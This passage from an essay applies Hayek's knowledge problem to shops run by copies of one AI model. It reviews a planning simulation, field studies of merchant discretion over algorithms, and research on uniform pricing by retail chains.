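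Unlike Hayek's tin users, copies can attach the reason for a price to the price itself. A copy that is only ordering crates can read the price, while one that is checking its own freezer can search the shared record for the reason. A written summary could do both jobs in a small chain, but each copy can act on a price without first working out what a distant breakdown means for its own shop.

The internal price also depends on what a crate is worth, which the chain learns from what customers pay in an outside market. Hayek wrote that, across a whole economy, only the people themselves know the relative importance of their aims. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues on Project Syndicate that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as processing it, so a machine that could do all the calculations would not fully answer him. Acemoglu adds that information doesn't guarantee good aims.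 In the early 1930s Stalin had enough information about Ukraine, and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

### A simulated planner

A simulation from June 2026, analysed in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), appears at first to settle the matter in favour of central planning. The program creates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. In one arrangement, a planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3%, calculates what every sector must produce to supply the others, and gives priority to essential goods. In another, firms respond to prices that rise and fall with demand over ten rounds. A second version of the market has stronger protection against shortages.

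The program scores each arrangement on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and unstable prices, so lower scores are better. Over ten economies, the planner averaged 0.102, the ordinary market 0.307 and the improved market 0.268. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the ordinary market and 67% for the improved market.

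Fernández Salguero also explains why this result is weak evidence about real planning. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and lets no new ones enter, so 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy had no firm at all. The planner sets a target for every sector and has the full table of what each sector needs from the others, which the firms don't use. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever the planner does. The planner won in another hundred economies too, but it had the same advantages in all of them.

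The simulation's most important limit for Hayek's question is how the planner learns about local conditions. The program averages each region's hidden information, adds some noise and gives the planner the result, so it supplies much of what Hayek thought a planner could not get. The title also refers to polycentric planning, in which several centres each have some authority of their own, but no region in the simulation decides anything. Fernández Salguero proposes a version with regional planners that exchange prices, bids and contracts, which would be closer to a test of model copies that make decisions locally.

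The simulation solved a network of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so the size of the calculation is no longer a good objection to planning on this scale.

### What local discretion has been worth

Field studies of shops give some idea of what head offices lose by ignoring local knowledge or by trusting the people who have it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes a trial at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their changes lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones.

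Past sales are probably the poorest guide for the growing products. The merchants also had information from suppliers that the tool lacked. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that researchers learned in interviews that buyers regularly pick up such information, for instance over a drink with a friend at the parts maker Bosch. The article recommends extracting this private information and adding it to the data-driven decision. This would send the facts to the decision, but it works only if the buyer passes on what the friend said.

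Letting local staff set prices has also had mixed results. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff adjust prices in the field. Researchers calculated that setting prices centrally for each market, using information the company already had, could have raised profits by up to 27% over what the staff achieved. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a trial at a pharmacy chain in which managers who received authority over prices did not use it for two months. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

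Many chains do the opposite and charge nearly the same price everywhere. NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018) summarises a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, who estimated that uniform pricing costs American food, drug and general stores 7 to 9% of their profits compared with flexible prices. In their 2019 revision, they put the loss at 1.6% of revenue. This is not necessarily a smaller loss, because a shop's profit is usually a small part of its revenue.

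This loss comes mostly from ignoring factors such as local incomes, which change slowly and can be looked up by a head office. It therefore shows the cost of not adapting prices to each place, but is much weaker evidence of the value of knowing what happened there this morning. Chains may also have other reasons for uniform prices, such as avoiding customer complaints or price wars in particular towns.

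In the studies of discretion, the result of overruling the tool depends on both what the merchant knows and how well he judges, so bad judgement can hide the value of a good fact. A chain that uses copies of one model could separate the two. It could have the model make each decision twice, once with the Mill Road instance's notes in its context and once without them, and carry out one of the two decisions at random. Because the same model would make both decisions, the difference in profit would measure what the notes were worth.
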